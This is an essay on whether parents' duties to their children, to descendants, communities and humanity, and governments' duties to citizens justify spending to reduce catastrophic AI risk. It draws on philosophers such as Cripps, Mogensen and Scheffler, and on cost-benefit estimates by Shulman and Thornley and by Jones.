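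*Individual Climate Justice Duties* (Cripps, 2020) considers what individuals should do when no collective scheme exists. The duty it discusses is a general one of climate justice, which applies to parents and non-parents alike. Cripps thinks people should act with others who are already motivated, as far as they can without unreasonable sacrifice. They should work out what different groups need and where their own skills and influence would help most. They should then allow for other people's mistakes and adjust their plans as the facts change.

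Suppose 50 people are stranded on an island before a storm, and 20 people on the mainland want to rescue them. One big boat would probably work best, but in some weather only small boats could go. A rescuer who is good at repairs would normally work on the big boat, but if everyone else is already doing that, she should prepare to crew a small one. Similarly, a lawyer worried about AI might achieve more by helping to draft legislation than by adding to a well-funded research project.

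Cripps discusses two replies to the objection that one person makes no difference. Some philosophers appeal to expected consequences, since one contribution might push a collective effort past a threshold and trigger a large change. For a parent, that calculation again gives five in a billion. Julia Nefsky argues instead that people can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. On her view, they have a reason to contribute if success is uncertain and depends partly on whether enough people take part, and it is uncertain whether enough will.

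Nefsky's reply probably suits parents better, because many of them want to be among the people who kept their children safe. But, as Cripps notes, it gives them a reason to act without establishing a duty, and it also leaves open how strong that reason is. A mother who could spend an evening on AI risk also has a reason to spend it helping her son with his reading, which would make a difference he notices.

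Cripps admits that finding out where to help might take more effort than the duty can reasonably require, and suggests relying on established groups. Relying on them is harder with AI, because groups that want to prevent a catastrophe disagree about which policies would make one less likely.

### Bystanders and contributors

Adriana Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, thinks Cripps gives people who cause harm the duties of bystanders. Cripps compared climate change to a broken dam above a populated area. Bystanders could pull individual victims out of the water, but they would do better to organise and repair the dam. Placani replies that greenhouse gas emitters are more like people tearing pieces off the dam, and that they should stop before they do anything else. She adds that efforts to promote collective action can be inefficient too.

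Placani's own example involves ten strangers in a subway car, each holding a strap. Unknown to them, the straps are connected to a rope around an innocent person's neck, and their combined weight is tightening it. No single passenger's weight makes a discernible difference. Once they realise what is happening, they should all let go if they can, and Placani thinks the same would be true of a billion passengers. If she is right, people have a duty to stop contributing to a collective harm even when stopping alone won't prevent it.

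Most parents are much closer to being bystanders to AI risk than to climate change, so Cripps's emphasis on organising fits them fairly well. Paying for a chatbot may add a little to the danger, but it is hard to say how much would be too much. Placani reports a test for emitters, which asks whether someone emits more than everyone could each emit without making climate change worse, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI subscriptions.

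An engineer who believes that her own work makes a catastrophe more likely can't excuse herself by saying that her company would carry on without her. This argument doesn't apply if she believes her work makes AI safer, though she may be wrong about that. She owes the duty to stop doing harm to everyone she endangers, whether or not she has children, but carrying on is plausibly worse if her own child is among them.

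### Cheap acts and powerful people

Some acts take so little effort that even a weak reason might justify them. Suppose an election would change the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding it. Voting for the safer candidate then lowers each person's risk of death by one in a billion. If a mother of two values each child's life at $100 million, her vote is worth 20 cents to her as a parent. Counting everyone alive, the same vote would save eight lives in expectation.

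Twenty cents is too little to justify spending an hour voting. But a mother who is going to vote anyway can take AI into account with no extra effort if she already knows where the candidates stand on it. If she has no other preference between them, even a small reason is enough to decide her vote.

Campaigning takes longer but can multiply a parent's effect. Cripps notes that parents can support existing campaigns, and that parental networks such as the British website Mumsnet already have recognised political influence. If a campaigner persuades a thousand other parents to give $5,000 each, she lowers her own children's risk by five in a million. At $100 million a child, that is worth $1,000 to her. This might well justify a few evenings' work, though most campaigners probably won't be that persuasive.

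On the same valuation, giving up $5,000 for two children makes sense only if it lowers the risk by at least one in 40,000, which is 5,000 times the effect of the gift in the first example. A few people might have that much influence, such as an official who writes a rule that several companies have to follow, a researcher who finds a safety method that others adopt, or the head of an AI laboratory who delays a dangerous release.

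If a laboratory head could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points with one decision, each of her children's chance of dying would fall by one in a thousand. That is about an eighth of an American child's ordinary risk of dying between the ages of five and 25, and parents accept inconvenience for much smaller reductions. Her duty to her children could therefore require her to make the decision even if she cared about nobody else. It would also save an expected eight million people alive today, so she has a far stronger impartial reason to make it.

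Cripps similarly thinks that a person's position affects what she should do, because a president, a pope or the head of a large company can often achieve more for the same personal sacrifice. The fourth premise of the parental argument is plausible for people like these, but much less so for parents who can offer only money and a vote.

### What if everyone alive counts equally?

The example's figure of $125 per life for everyone alive is optimistic. The careers charity 80,000 Hours once estimated that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. If this means one-hundredth of the existing risk, and the spending has to continue for 30 years, then $3 billion would cut a 10% risk (roughly Ord's estimate for AI this century) to 9.9%. Each expected life saved would then cost $375, compared with the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of $4,500 to save a life through measures such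 as distributing bed nets.

The estimate rests on uncertain assumptions, so AI safety's apparently large advantage may not hold. Nobody has measured how much $3 billion lowers the risk, and the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser thought the risk was substantially harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours had assumed, given the projects available to fund. Returns also diminish. An 80,000 Hours newsletter suggested that reducing existential risk from all causes by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, while the next point might cost over $100 billion. Most people alive today will also die of other causes within a century, so a later catastrophe would kill fewer of the people this calculation is meant to count.

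The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gives newer estimates of the risk, but not of how far spending would reduce it. Its median expert expected a 5% risk of mass death from rapid AI progress. If $3 billion removed one-hundredth of that risk, each expected life saved would cost $750 if the catastrophe killed everyone and $7,500 if it killed a tenth of humanity. At the 1% risk expected from slow progress, those costs would be $3,750 and $37,500. GiveWell's $4,500 falls well within the combined range, so even someone who cares equally about everyone alive could reasonably choose either cause.

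If the case is that close with eight billion beneficiaries, duties to two of them can't make AI safety a priority for an ordinary donor. But they might help someone who has already decided to give money away choose a charity. AI safety work protects a comfortable American family very slightly, and bed nets don't protect it at all, so a mother who can't tell which would save more lives might reasonably choose AI safety for her children's sake. If she hasn't yet decided to give the money away, though, the same concern favours spending it on her children.

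## Do duties to family and community reach future generations?

A parent who considers only her two children has little reason to give money to AI safety. But if her duties extend to her grandchildren and everyone descended from them, the number of people she has special reason to protect could grow without limit. Partiality might then lead her to the same conclusion as longtermism.

Whether a person's duties to family and community reach future generations depends on how quickly her concern fades from one generation to the next, and on whether she owes anything to descendants who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

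### Concern passed from parent to child

John Rawls and John Passmore both started from the fact that generations overlap. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing which generation they belonged to. He assumed that they cared about their immediate descendants, as heads of families do, to ensure that they would save something for those who came later. In *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974), Passmore described a chain of love in which parents love their children, who will love children of their own. Each generation therefore has a reason to leave the next a world in good order, without anyone having to love a stranger a thousand years away.

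The chain works badly for slow dangers. If everyone looks only two generations ahead, nobody acts on a threat that is four generations away, even if acting later will be useless. This is a smaller problem for AI risk if the danger arrives within decades, as many researchers expect.

Rawls and Passmore used the chain to support a general duty towards the next generation. Cripps makes a narrower argument, in which each parent's duty is still to her own child. Someone whose child falls seriously ill has suffered a harm that nothing can compensate for. So even if a mother owes her grandchildren nothing directly, she can't protect her daughter's chance of a decent life without also protecting them, and perhaps her great-grandchildren.

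The daughter may never have children, and having them would be her own choice. Cripps replies that for many people the chance to be a parent is central to a good life, and parents can't assume that their child will be an exception. If the daughter had to choose between exposing a child to great suffering and having no child, she would lose something important either way, so her parents should spare her that choice if they can.

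The indirect argument adds little to the case for preventing an AI catastrophe in ten years, which would kill the daughter herself, but it matters more for later catastrophes. Suppose the daughter is five now and has a child at 30. If a catastrophe came in 75 years, she would be 80, with few years left to lose, but her child would be 50 and her grandchildren might be about 20. On the indirect argument, their deaths would harm her too. The argument can't easily extend to much later catastrophes, because one long after her death would affect her only if she could foresee it, or if events after people die can make their lives go worse.

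### Did parents cause their descendants?

Cripps also considers a direct duty to more distant descendants, which she admits is more speculative. It relies on the causal account of parental duties, so it applies only to biological parents. By having a child, they start a line of other vulnerable people and may owe those people protection for the same reason.

An obvious objection is that the daughter, not her mother, decides whether there will be grandchildren. Cripps answers with two cases in which Anna pushes a boulder down a hill. In the first, it will hit nobody unless Jane knocks it towards Sara. In the second, it will crush Jane's leg unless she diverts it into Sara. Anna clearly shares responsibility for Sara's injury in the second case, because Jane could have prevented it only by making a great sacrifice. Cripps thinks giving up biological children would be a comparable sacrifice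 for many people, so their parents share responsibility for the grandchildren.

Cripps doesn't think this duty lasts forever. On her view, people acquire parental duties only if a child is a reasonably foreseeable result of something they could reasonably have avoided. A couple whose careful contraception fails may not meet that condition. Similarly, she thinks that at some point the chance of having descendants becomes too small to create a duty to them. She gives no figures for this, but if every family has at most one child, and each child has an 80% chance of becoming a parent, the chance that the line survives falls below 1% in the 21st generation after the first child.

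The direct argument gives a much stronger reason to prevent descendants' suffering than to prevent extinction. If AI killed everyone in 2060, descendants who would have been born in 2100 would never exist, so nobody would have brought them into a dangerous world. Similarly, a couple who decide against having children don't wrong the grandchildren they would have had. The duty does cover descendants who are alive when a catastrophe happens, and those born later into a world that AI systems control.

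### Communities and projects that outlast a life

Partial concern can also extend forward through a community. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, describes the political philosopher Avner de-Shalit's view that a moral community can span generations. De-Shalit thinks people should prioritise those nearer to them in time to the extent that nearness goes with belonging to the same community. A childless teacher can therefore have duties to the future of her town or religion. These duties weaken as later members share less with her, which could happen quickly if AI transforms how people live.

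Scheffler offers a reason that doesn't depend on children or a particular community. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine learning that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their own peaceful death. Their lives would be no shorter, but he expects that many of their activities, such as cancer research, would seem pointless. In a second scenario, everyone becomes infertile, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. He thinks people would still despair. If he is right, the value people find in their own lives depends partly on others living after them.

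These are predictions about how people would react, and some would surely react differently. The value of friendship and music may not depend on anyone living after us. A cancer researcher needs humanity to last long enough for patients to benefit from her work, but not for a billion years. So on Scheffler's argument, extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, but the loss isn't multiplied by the number of people who might have lived.

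It also gives parents a reason to worry about an outcome that the duty to keep their children alive doesn't cover. Suppose AI systems took control and let everyone live out a comfortable life, but allowed no more births. A mother's children would be safe, but much of what they cared about might become pointless.

### How fast may concern fade?

Economists who assess a project that costs money now and helps people later have to decide how much the future counts. Many use a formula from Frank Ramsey, *r = δ + ηg*. Here *r* is the lowest return that makes a project worthwhile, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how much less extra consumption matters as people become richer. The controversial term is *δ*, the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of people's welfare simply because they live later. William Nordhaus set it at 1.5% a year in his work on climate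 change. Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, and only to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct.

Most moral philosophers think that *δ*, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero, because someone's date of birth doesn't affect how much she matters. Mogensen, in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, replies that people can care more about some individuals without believing that others matter less. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think she has a higher moral status. On the view he calls discounting for kinship, the next generation are our children and later generations are more distant relatives, so our special concern for them may decline as they become more distant.

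Parfit raised two objections to using kinship to support a standard discount rate. First, he thought special relationships made no difference to how wrong it is to inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because most people would object much more strongly to diverting a runaway trolley towards one person if that person were their own child. Second, Parfit argued that kinship adds to the concern people owe everyone, so it can never justify counting a descendant for less than a stranger, as a constant rate eventually does. At 1.5% a year, someone living in 500 years counts for 1/1,710 as much as someone alive now, which would be acceptable only if people could also value one of their own above 1,710 living strangers.

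Mogensen accepts that the discount rate must fall over time. Economists usually dislike a falling rate because a government that uses one may make plans it will later want to reverse. He replies that later generations are different people with different loyalties, so they needn't agree with the present generation.

Mogensen suggests that even the most distant descendants should count for at least about 1/500 as much as people alive now. Some longtermists expect a quadrillion future people, who at that weight would together count for as much as two trillion living people, or 250 times the present population. Mogensen concedes that his view may still require very great sacrifices for the future.

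Lloyd defends discounting on a different basis. He imagines a woman who can disarm only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and another that will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he has asked would disarm the first. He also cites a 2003 survey in which the median respondent thought saving 324 lives a century from now was as good as saving 100 this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year.

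Lloyd explains this by saying that people who live at about the same time share a responsibility. The woman in the bunker and someone alive next week can both affect almost all the same future events, whereas someone alive in seventy years can't affect anything that happens before then. Lloyd thinks this shared responsibility could create a special obligation even between strangers, though the tie seems too weak for that. Mogensen considers the related idea that people who live through the same moment in history owe one another solidarity, and doubts that it counts for much.

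Lloyd also thinks there must be a minimum weight for distant lives, since no date is so remote that one life today should outweigh a billion lives then. But he would allow a lower minimum than Mogensen. Using optimistic estimates, he supposes that $3,500 could either save one life from malaria or add 500 expected future lives by reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. If each distant life counts for somewhat less than 1/500 as much as a present life, the money should go to malaria. Lloyd finds that plausible, while Mogensen's minimum would make the two options about equal. Neither has a good way to test his figure, so the choice between these causes depends on a guess.

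Discounting may also matter less than this comparison suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, agree that special duties weaken over time, but conclude that this probably doesn't weaken the case for reducing existential risk. Extinction in the near future would kill the people whom discounting favours.

### What if concern halves with each generation?

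Suppose a mother cares half as much about each grandchild as about each child, a quarter as much about each great-grandchild, and so on, halving with each generation. If everyone has two children, each of her children will give her two grandchildren, who together count as much as one child, and four great-grandchildren, who together also count as much as one child. Her total concern is therefore the same for every generation, and a line lasting 100 more generations would count for 100 children.

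Now suppose people have 1.6 children on average. For each of her children, the grandchildren count for 0.8 of a child, the great-grandchildren for 0.64, and the next generation for 0.512. However long the line lasts, these later generations together never count for more than four children. In general, the total has a limit whenever the number of children per person, multiplied by the fraction of concern that remains from one generation to the next, is less than one.

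| Children per person | Concern left after each generation | All later generations, per child |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One half | No limit |
| 1.6 | One half | 4 children |
| 2 | One third | 2 children |
| 1.6 | One third | 1.1 children |
| 2 | One tenth | 0.25 children |

If each person has 1.6 children and a mother's concern halves with each generation, her two children and their descendants matter to her as much as ten children would. Counting descendants therefore makes her $5,000 gift to AI safety five times as valuable to her family. It also makes swimming lessons five times as valuable, since a child who drowns has no descendants. If the lessons did 1,600 times as much good as the gift when she counted only her children, they still do when she counts their descendants.

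Even where the total has no limit, it grows slowly. Suppose each child matters to her a million times as much as a stranger, and she has two lines of descent. If each generation of each line matters as much as one child, her total concern for these descendants would take 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years, to match her concern for the eight billion people alive today. By then the comparison would make little sense, because her descendants might include almost everyone and partiality towards them would hardly favour anyone. After 33 generations, her family tree would have more than eight billion places, so the same people would have to fill many of them.

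Partiality therefore doesn't usually lead to longtermism. The longtermist conclusion depends on the minimum weight for strangers that Parfit, Mogensen and Lloyd all accept. If every future stranger has some fixed weight, enough of them can together outweigh the people close to us, but that weight comes from general concern for people, not from kinship. Someone who thinks that nobody loses anything by never existing can deny that the weight applies in the case of extinction, and so avoid the longtermist conclusion.

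### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a very long time.

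Parfit argues that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Someone who cares equally about everyone now alive, and about nobody else, should disagree. For her, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. A mother who cares only about her children gets the same ratio if the war kills at random. Counting her descendants doesn't change this, because if her children die, her line ends and the people who rebuild the world are other people's descendants.

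Her answer changes if her family lives on a remote island that would survive the war that kills 99% of people. Almost everything she fears would then happen only if the war killed everyone, so she would agree with Parfit for a reason that has nothing to do with the future. A member of a religious community might agree with him for yet another reason, since a small group of survivors could keep the faith alive. Community loyalty and Scheffler's argument both give weight to the survival of a few people, even if they are strangers.

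These differences affect which dangers to prioritise. Suppose one programme would cut the chance of a pandemic that kills half of humanity by one percentage point, and another would cut the chance of extinction from AI by 0.1 points. The first lowers each child's risk of death by 0.5 points and the second by 0.1 points, so a parent should prefer the first. A longtermist would probably prefer the second, because humanity could recover from the pandemic. Family duty therefore gives a reason to prevent AI catastrophes, but no reason to focus on those that would cause extinction.

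### How bad do people think extinction is?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced his 99% with 80%, so that the difference between the lesser catastrophe and extinction is a fifth of humanity, which should make it easier to choose as the greater difference. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

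They also tried four other versions. One replaced humans with zebras, and another made people infertile instead of killing them. A third asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth said that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future that was better than today in every way. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
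|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Catastrophe makes people infertile | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The studies began with 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans and 196 students. Every change from the first version was statistically significant except the American result for infertility, which fell just short. Parfit's guess was right, at least when people aren't prompted to think about the future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long-term consequences. But people who worked on reducing existential risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad.

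This doesn't prove that most people are partial, because the questions were about humanity and didn't mention anyone's family. Someone with equal concern for everyone alive would give the same answer as a devoted parent. The infertility version bears more directly on Scheffler's view, because nobody is killed in it. Even so, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans thought the first difference was greater. Many people apparently care more about individuals losing the chance to have children than about humanity ending. That doesn't refute Scheffler, who is concerned with whether life would still seem worthwhile, but it suggests that humanity's survival matters less to people than he supposes.

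*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that about two-thirds of American and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. One of the reasons people endorsed most strongly was that it would mean failing in a duty to protect future generations. But when Americans ranked eight social issues by priority, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

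The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to be society's top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority. This cut the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants' priorities barely moved. People seem to recognise a duty to future generations, but neither that duty nor the odds of extinction seem to determine what they put first. Healthcare and education help their own families now, which might partly explain the ranking, though the researchers didn't test this.

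### Humanity as the widest circle

People can be partial towards groups much larger than their families, the largest usually being humanity. Mogensen explains how a group could have partial reasons that none of its members has alone. In his example, Hiroko's son and Nadezhda's daughter are drowning alongside a stranger, and the two women can save two people only if they work together. Nadezhda has no personal reason to prefer Hiroko's son to the stranger, yet the women together have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, everyone now alive might together have reason to put the next generation first, because those people will be our children. Mogensen thinks this perspective suits problems that need international cooperation, such as AI risk.

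From that perspective there are no human strangers, now or in the future. Mogensen admits that this just happens to be true. If astronauts found other human beings on a distant planet, those people would have claims on us too, so their absence can't justify caring less about our own distant descendants. Advanced AIs might be non-human strangers.

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He thought it was enough that humans matter to us. He didn't claim that they matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thought there was no such point of view. He also denied that favouring humans is like racism. He argued that people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone, whereas racists usually feel the need to add some further claim about the people they despise. Williams imagined wise and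 benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better without us. He thought that if some humans offered to help the aliens, the rest of us could fairly ask which side those humans were on.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, sees no impartial reason to prefer human values to those of AI systems. He expects advanced systems to be conscious and to share many human concepts because they learn from human writing. He would accept AI systems having some control over the future, just as he accepts this for human children whose values differ from his. He also points out that an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid strike, would leave other beings in our place.

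Williams could grant that impartial reasons don't favour humans, since he never relied on them, just as a mother can put her son first without showing that he is worth more than other boys. It is harder for him to show that belonging to the same species is a relationship worth valuing for itself, which David Miller requires for special obligations. Biology alone seems a weak basis. A shared history and culture look more promising, but AI systems trained on human writing might share in those too. On de-Shalit's view, AI successors that kept our values could belong to our community more fully than human descendants who had abandoned them. On Lloyd's view, an AI system that existed next year and was a moral agent might have a stronger claim on us than a human born ten thousand years from now.

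Loyalty to humanity has limits, as loyalty to family does. A father may feed his own children first, but he may not mistreat the neighbours' children. If AI systems can suffer, people who put humanity first would still have duties to those systems.

Barnett gives extra weight to people who exist now, and thinks it would be wrong to put the abstract survival of the species ahead of them. A parent can agree and still fear an AI takeover, because no AI successor to humanity, however admirable, would make up for the death of her child.

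## What do governments owe their own citizens?

A nation is between a family and humanity in size, and its government can tax and regulate all its members and negotiate for them. Most governments spend far more on their own citizens than on foreigners in greater need, and few people think this is wrong. Philosophers defend this partiality in at least three ways, which differ over who owes a special duty to whom.

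### Nationality, citizenship and trusteeship

In *On Nationality* (1995), David Miller starts from the nation, which he describes as a community whose members recognise one another as compatriots, share a homeland and a public culture, and see themselves as continuing a common history. He thinks this identity matters to people and supports the trust that democracy and the welfare state depend on. Members have obligations to one another, which they meet mainly through the state. What they owe depends partly on their public culture, so one nation may owe its members free health care while another does not. But it is hard to imagine a public culture that did not count protection from mass death among these obligations.

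Andrew Mason instead starts from citizenship, which he argues in "Special Obligations to Compatriots" (1997) is valuable because it gives people equal standing in a body that has great power over their lives, and a chance to help shape its laws. He thinks being a citizen partly means having obligations to take part in public life and to give some priority to fellow citizens' needs. Mason's account fully includes a naturalised immigrant who feels nothing for the national story, while Miller's does so less clearly. Mason's account works less well where a state denies some citizens equal standing, even though those citizens may need protection most.

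A third view, which goes back to Locke, treats government as a trustee. Someone who manages a pension fund may not give the money to famine relief, however generous she ought to be with her own salary. Similarly, officials hold their powers on behalf of the people they govern and must use them for those people's benefit. This duty comes from the role, so it doesn't require the nation to be valuable in itself. (Robert Goodin sees states' special responsibilities as a way of dividing up duties owed to everyone, which matters most when protecting citizens endangers foreigners.)

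Only Miller's and Mason's accounts directly give citizens duties to one another. Under either account, a voter who ignores a serious danger to her compatriots may be failing them. Under the trustee view, a minister who ignores the danger fails them, while a voter who ignores it is only being careless about her own affairs.

Protection from catastrophe is a central duty of the state on all three views, though none of them specifies how much money the state should spend on it.

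### Why the numbers change

In the invented example of a mother's $5,000 gift, $1 billion of AI safety work lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Her gift bought only a tiny part of that reduction, but a government could raise the whole $1 billion by taxing each American about $3. Each taxpayer would then get the full 0.1-point reduction, and nobody could leave others to pay for it.

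Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026) sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

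Suppose a programme cuts the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for each of 340 million Americans. It would save 340,000 lives in expectation. At $14.2 million per life, this benefit is worth about $4.8 trillion, or $14,200 per American.

Public spending on AI safety is tiny by comparison. The main federal body that tests advanced AI systems, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That is about three cents per American. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, received $55 million for all its AI research and measurement, which includes the centre's $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

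A year of the centre's funding is worth the money if it prevents 0.7 expected deaths, which means cutting each American's risk of death by about two in a billion. This break-even point is more useful than the gap between $4.8 trillion and $10 million, which doesn't show how much the government should spend because it compares the value of a result with the size of a budget.

This calculation leaves out foreigners, but it is impartial among citizens, since US agencies apply the same value to each of them, rich or poor. A state can therefore add up gains and losses among its own people without accepting that it should do the same for the whole world.

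### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic and 10% for one from AI. If the three risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly.

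A catastrophe that killed five billion of nine billion people would have at least a five-in-nine chance of killing any given American. After a small adjustment for people who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley conclude that Americans have on average about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, which they say is about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

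They then list measures the US government could fund, such as better protective equipment, vaccines for dangerous families of viruses, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They project a total cost of less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

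1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.
2. The lowest value of a statistical life that the Department of Transportation used for 2021 was about $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, a 7% annual discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.
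4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion.

The package therefore passes the test even if we give no weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Assuming that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

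The assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is the weakest input. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. The claim seems plausible, but it restates the assumption without giving evidence for it. On their cautious figures, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

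The argument is also mostly about pandemics. The detailed costs add up to about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. The $400 billion figure is therefore the wrong one to cite in support of AI spending, although the AI part is easier to justify because it costs so much less. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion would be worth spending if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

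### What is left for longtermism?

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they don't think it should guide governments. If the absence of future generations were an overwhelming loss, a government might have to cut Social Security to fund underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stay away from risky research. Voters would reject such policies, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their choice. Likewise, a trustee shouldn't spend her beneficiaries' money on a cause they don't support.

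They also think longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best ways to prevent extinction are often good ways to save living people, and returns diminish as measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects many people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first cuts the overall risk by half a percentage point, and the other then cuts it by only a quarter of a point. The example makes diminishing returns believable but doesn't show how steep they are.

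Longtermism still has one role in their proposal. Some projects do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and rebuild. The proposal is that governments should spend as much on these as citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds, and longtermists may try to persuade citizens to pay more. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. The same method could include what people would pay to protect their grandchildren.

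### Jones on how much of GDP to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers only AI. In an article by Gilson (2026), he describes two worst cases: someone uses AI to make a supervirus, or AI itself wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. In earlier work, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

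Jones starts with Covid-19. The disease posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, so a similar effort might be reasonable. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. The comparison is also limited because staying at home lowered people's own risk of infection but would not protect them from an AI catastrophe.

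His second argument uses the value of a statistical life, which he puts at $10 million. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year, before accounting for how effective the spending would be.

In his formal model, a representative person divides her income between consumption and safety. A single extinction risk arrives at the end of a period, ten years in the baseline case. If she spends *x*, the risk is

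δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*Nx*),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, *N* is the number of people, and α measures how effective their spending is. She should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to her as the extra chance of survival it could buy.

The baseline assumes that the risk, δ₀, is 1%, that half of it is removable, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. It gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that spending should be 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the answer.

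| Assumption (baseline value) | Lower value | Share of GDP | Higher value | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of risk that is removable (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the risk arrives (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

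Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the share to 29.5%. If spending is very effective, the share falls to 12.5%, because less money is needed to achieve most of the possible reduction in risk.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but it was zero in 33%. It is zero when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Cutting the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of its baseline value is enough by itself to make the best amount zero.

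These shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. At the baseline, ten years of spending lowers each person's risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the equations of the March 2025 draft, Jones seems to compare ten years of risk reduction with only one year of lost consumption. If the cost is counted in all ten years, even the first 1% of GDP doesn't seem worth the cost at the baseline, because it would cost each person $8,500 and lower her risk by about 0.03 percentage points, worth roughly $3,400. Jones repeats in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios, but by this arithmetic the draft doesn't support that claim.

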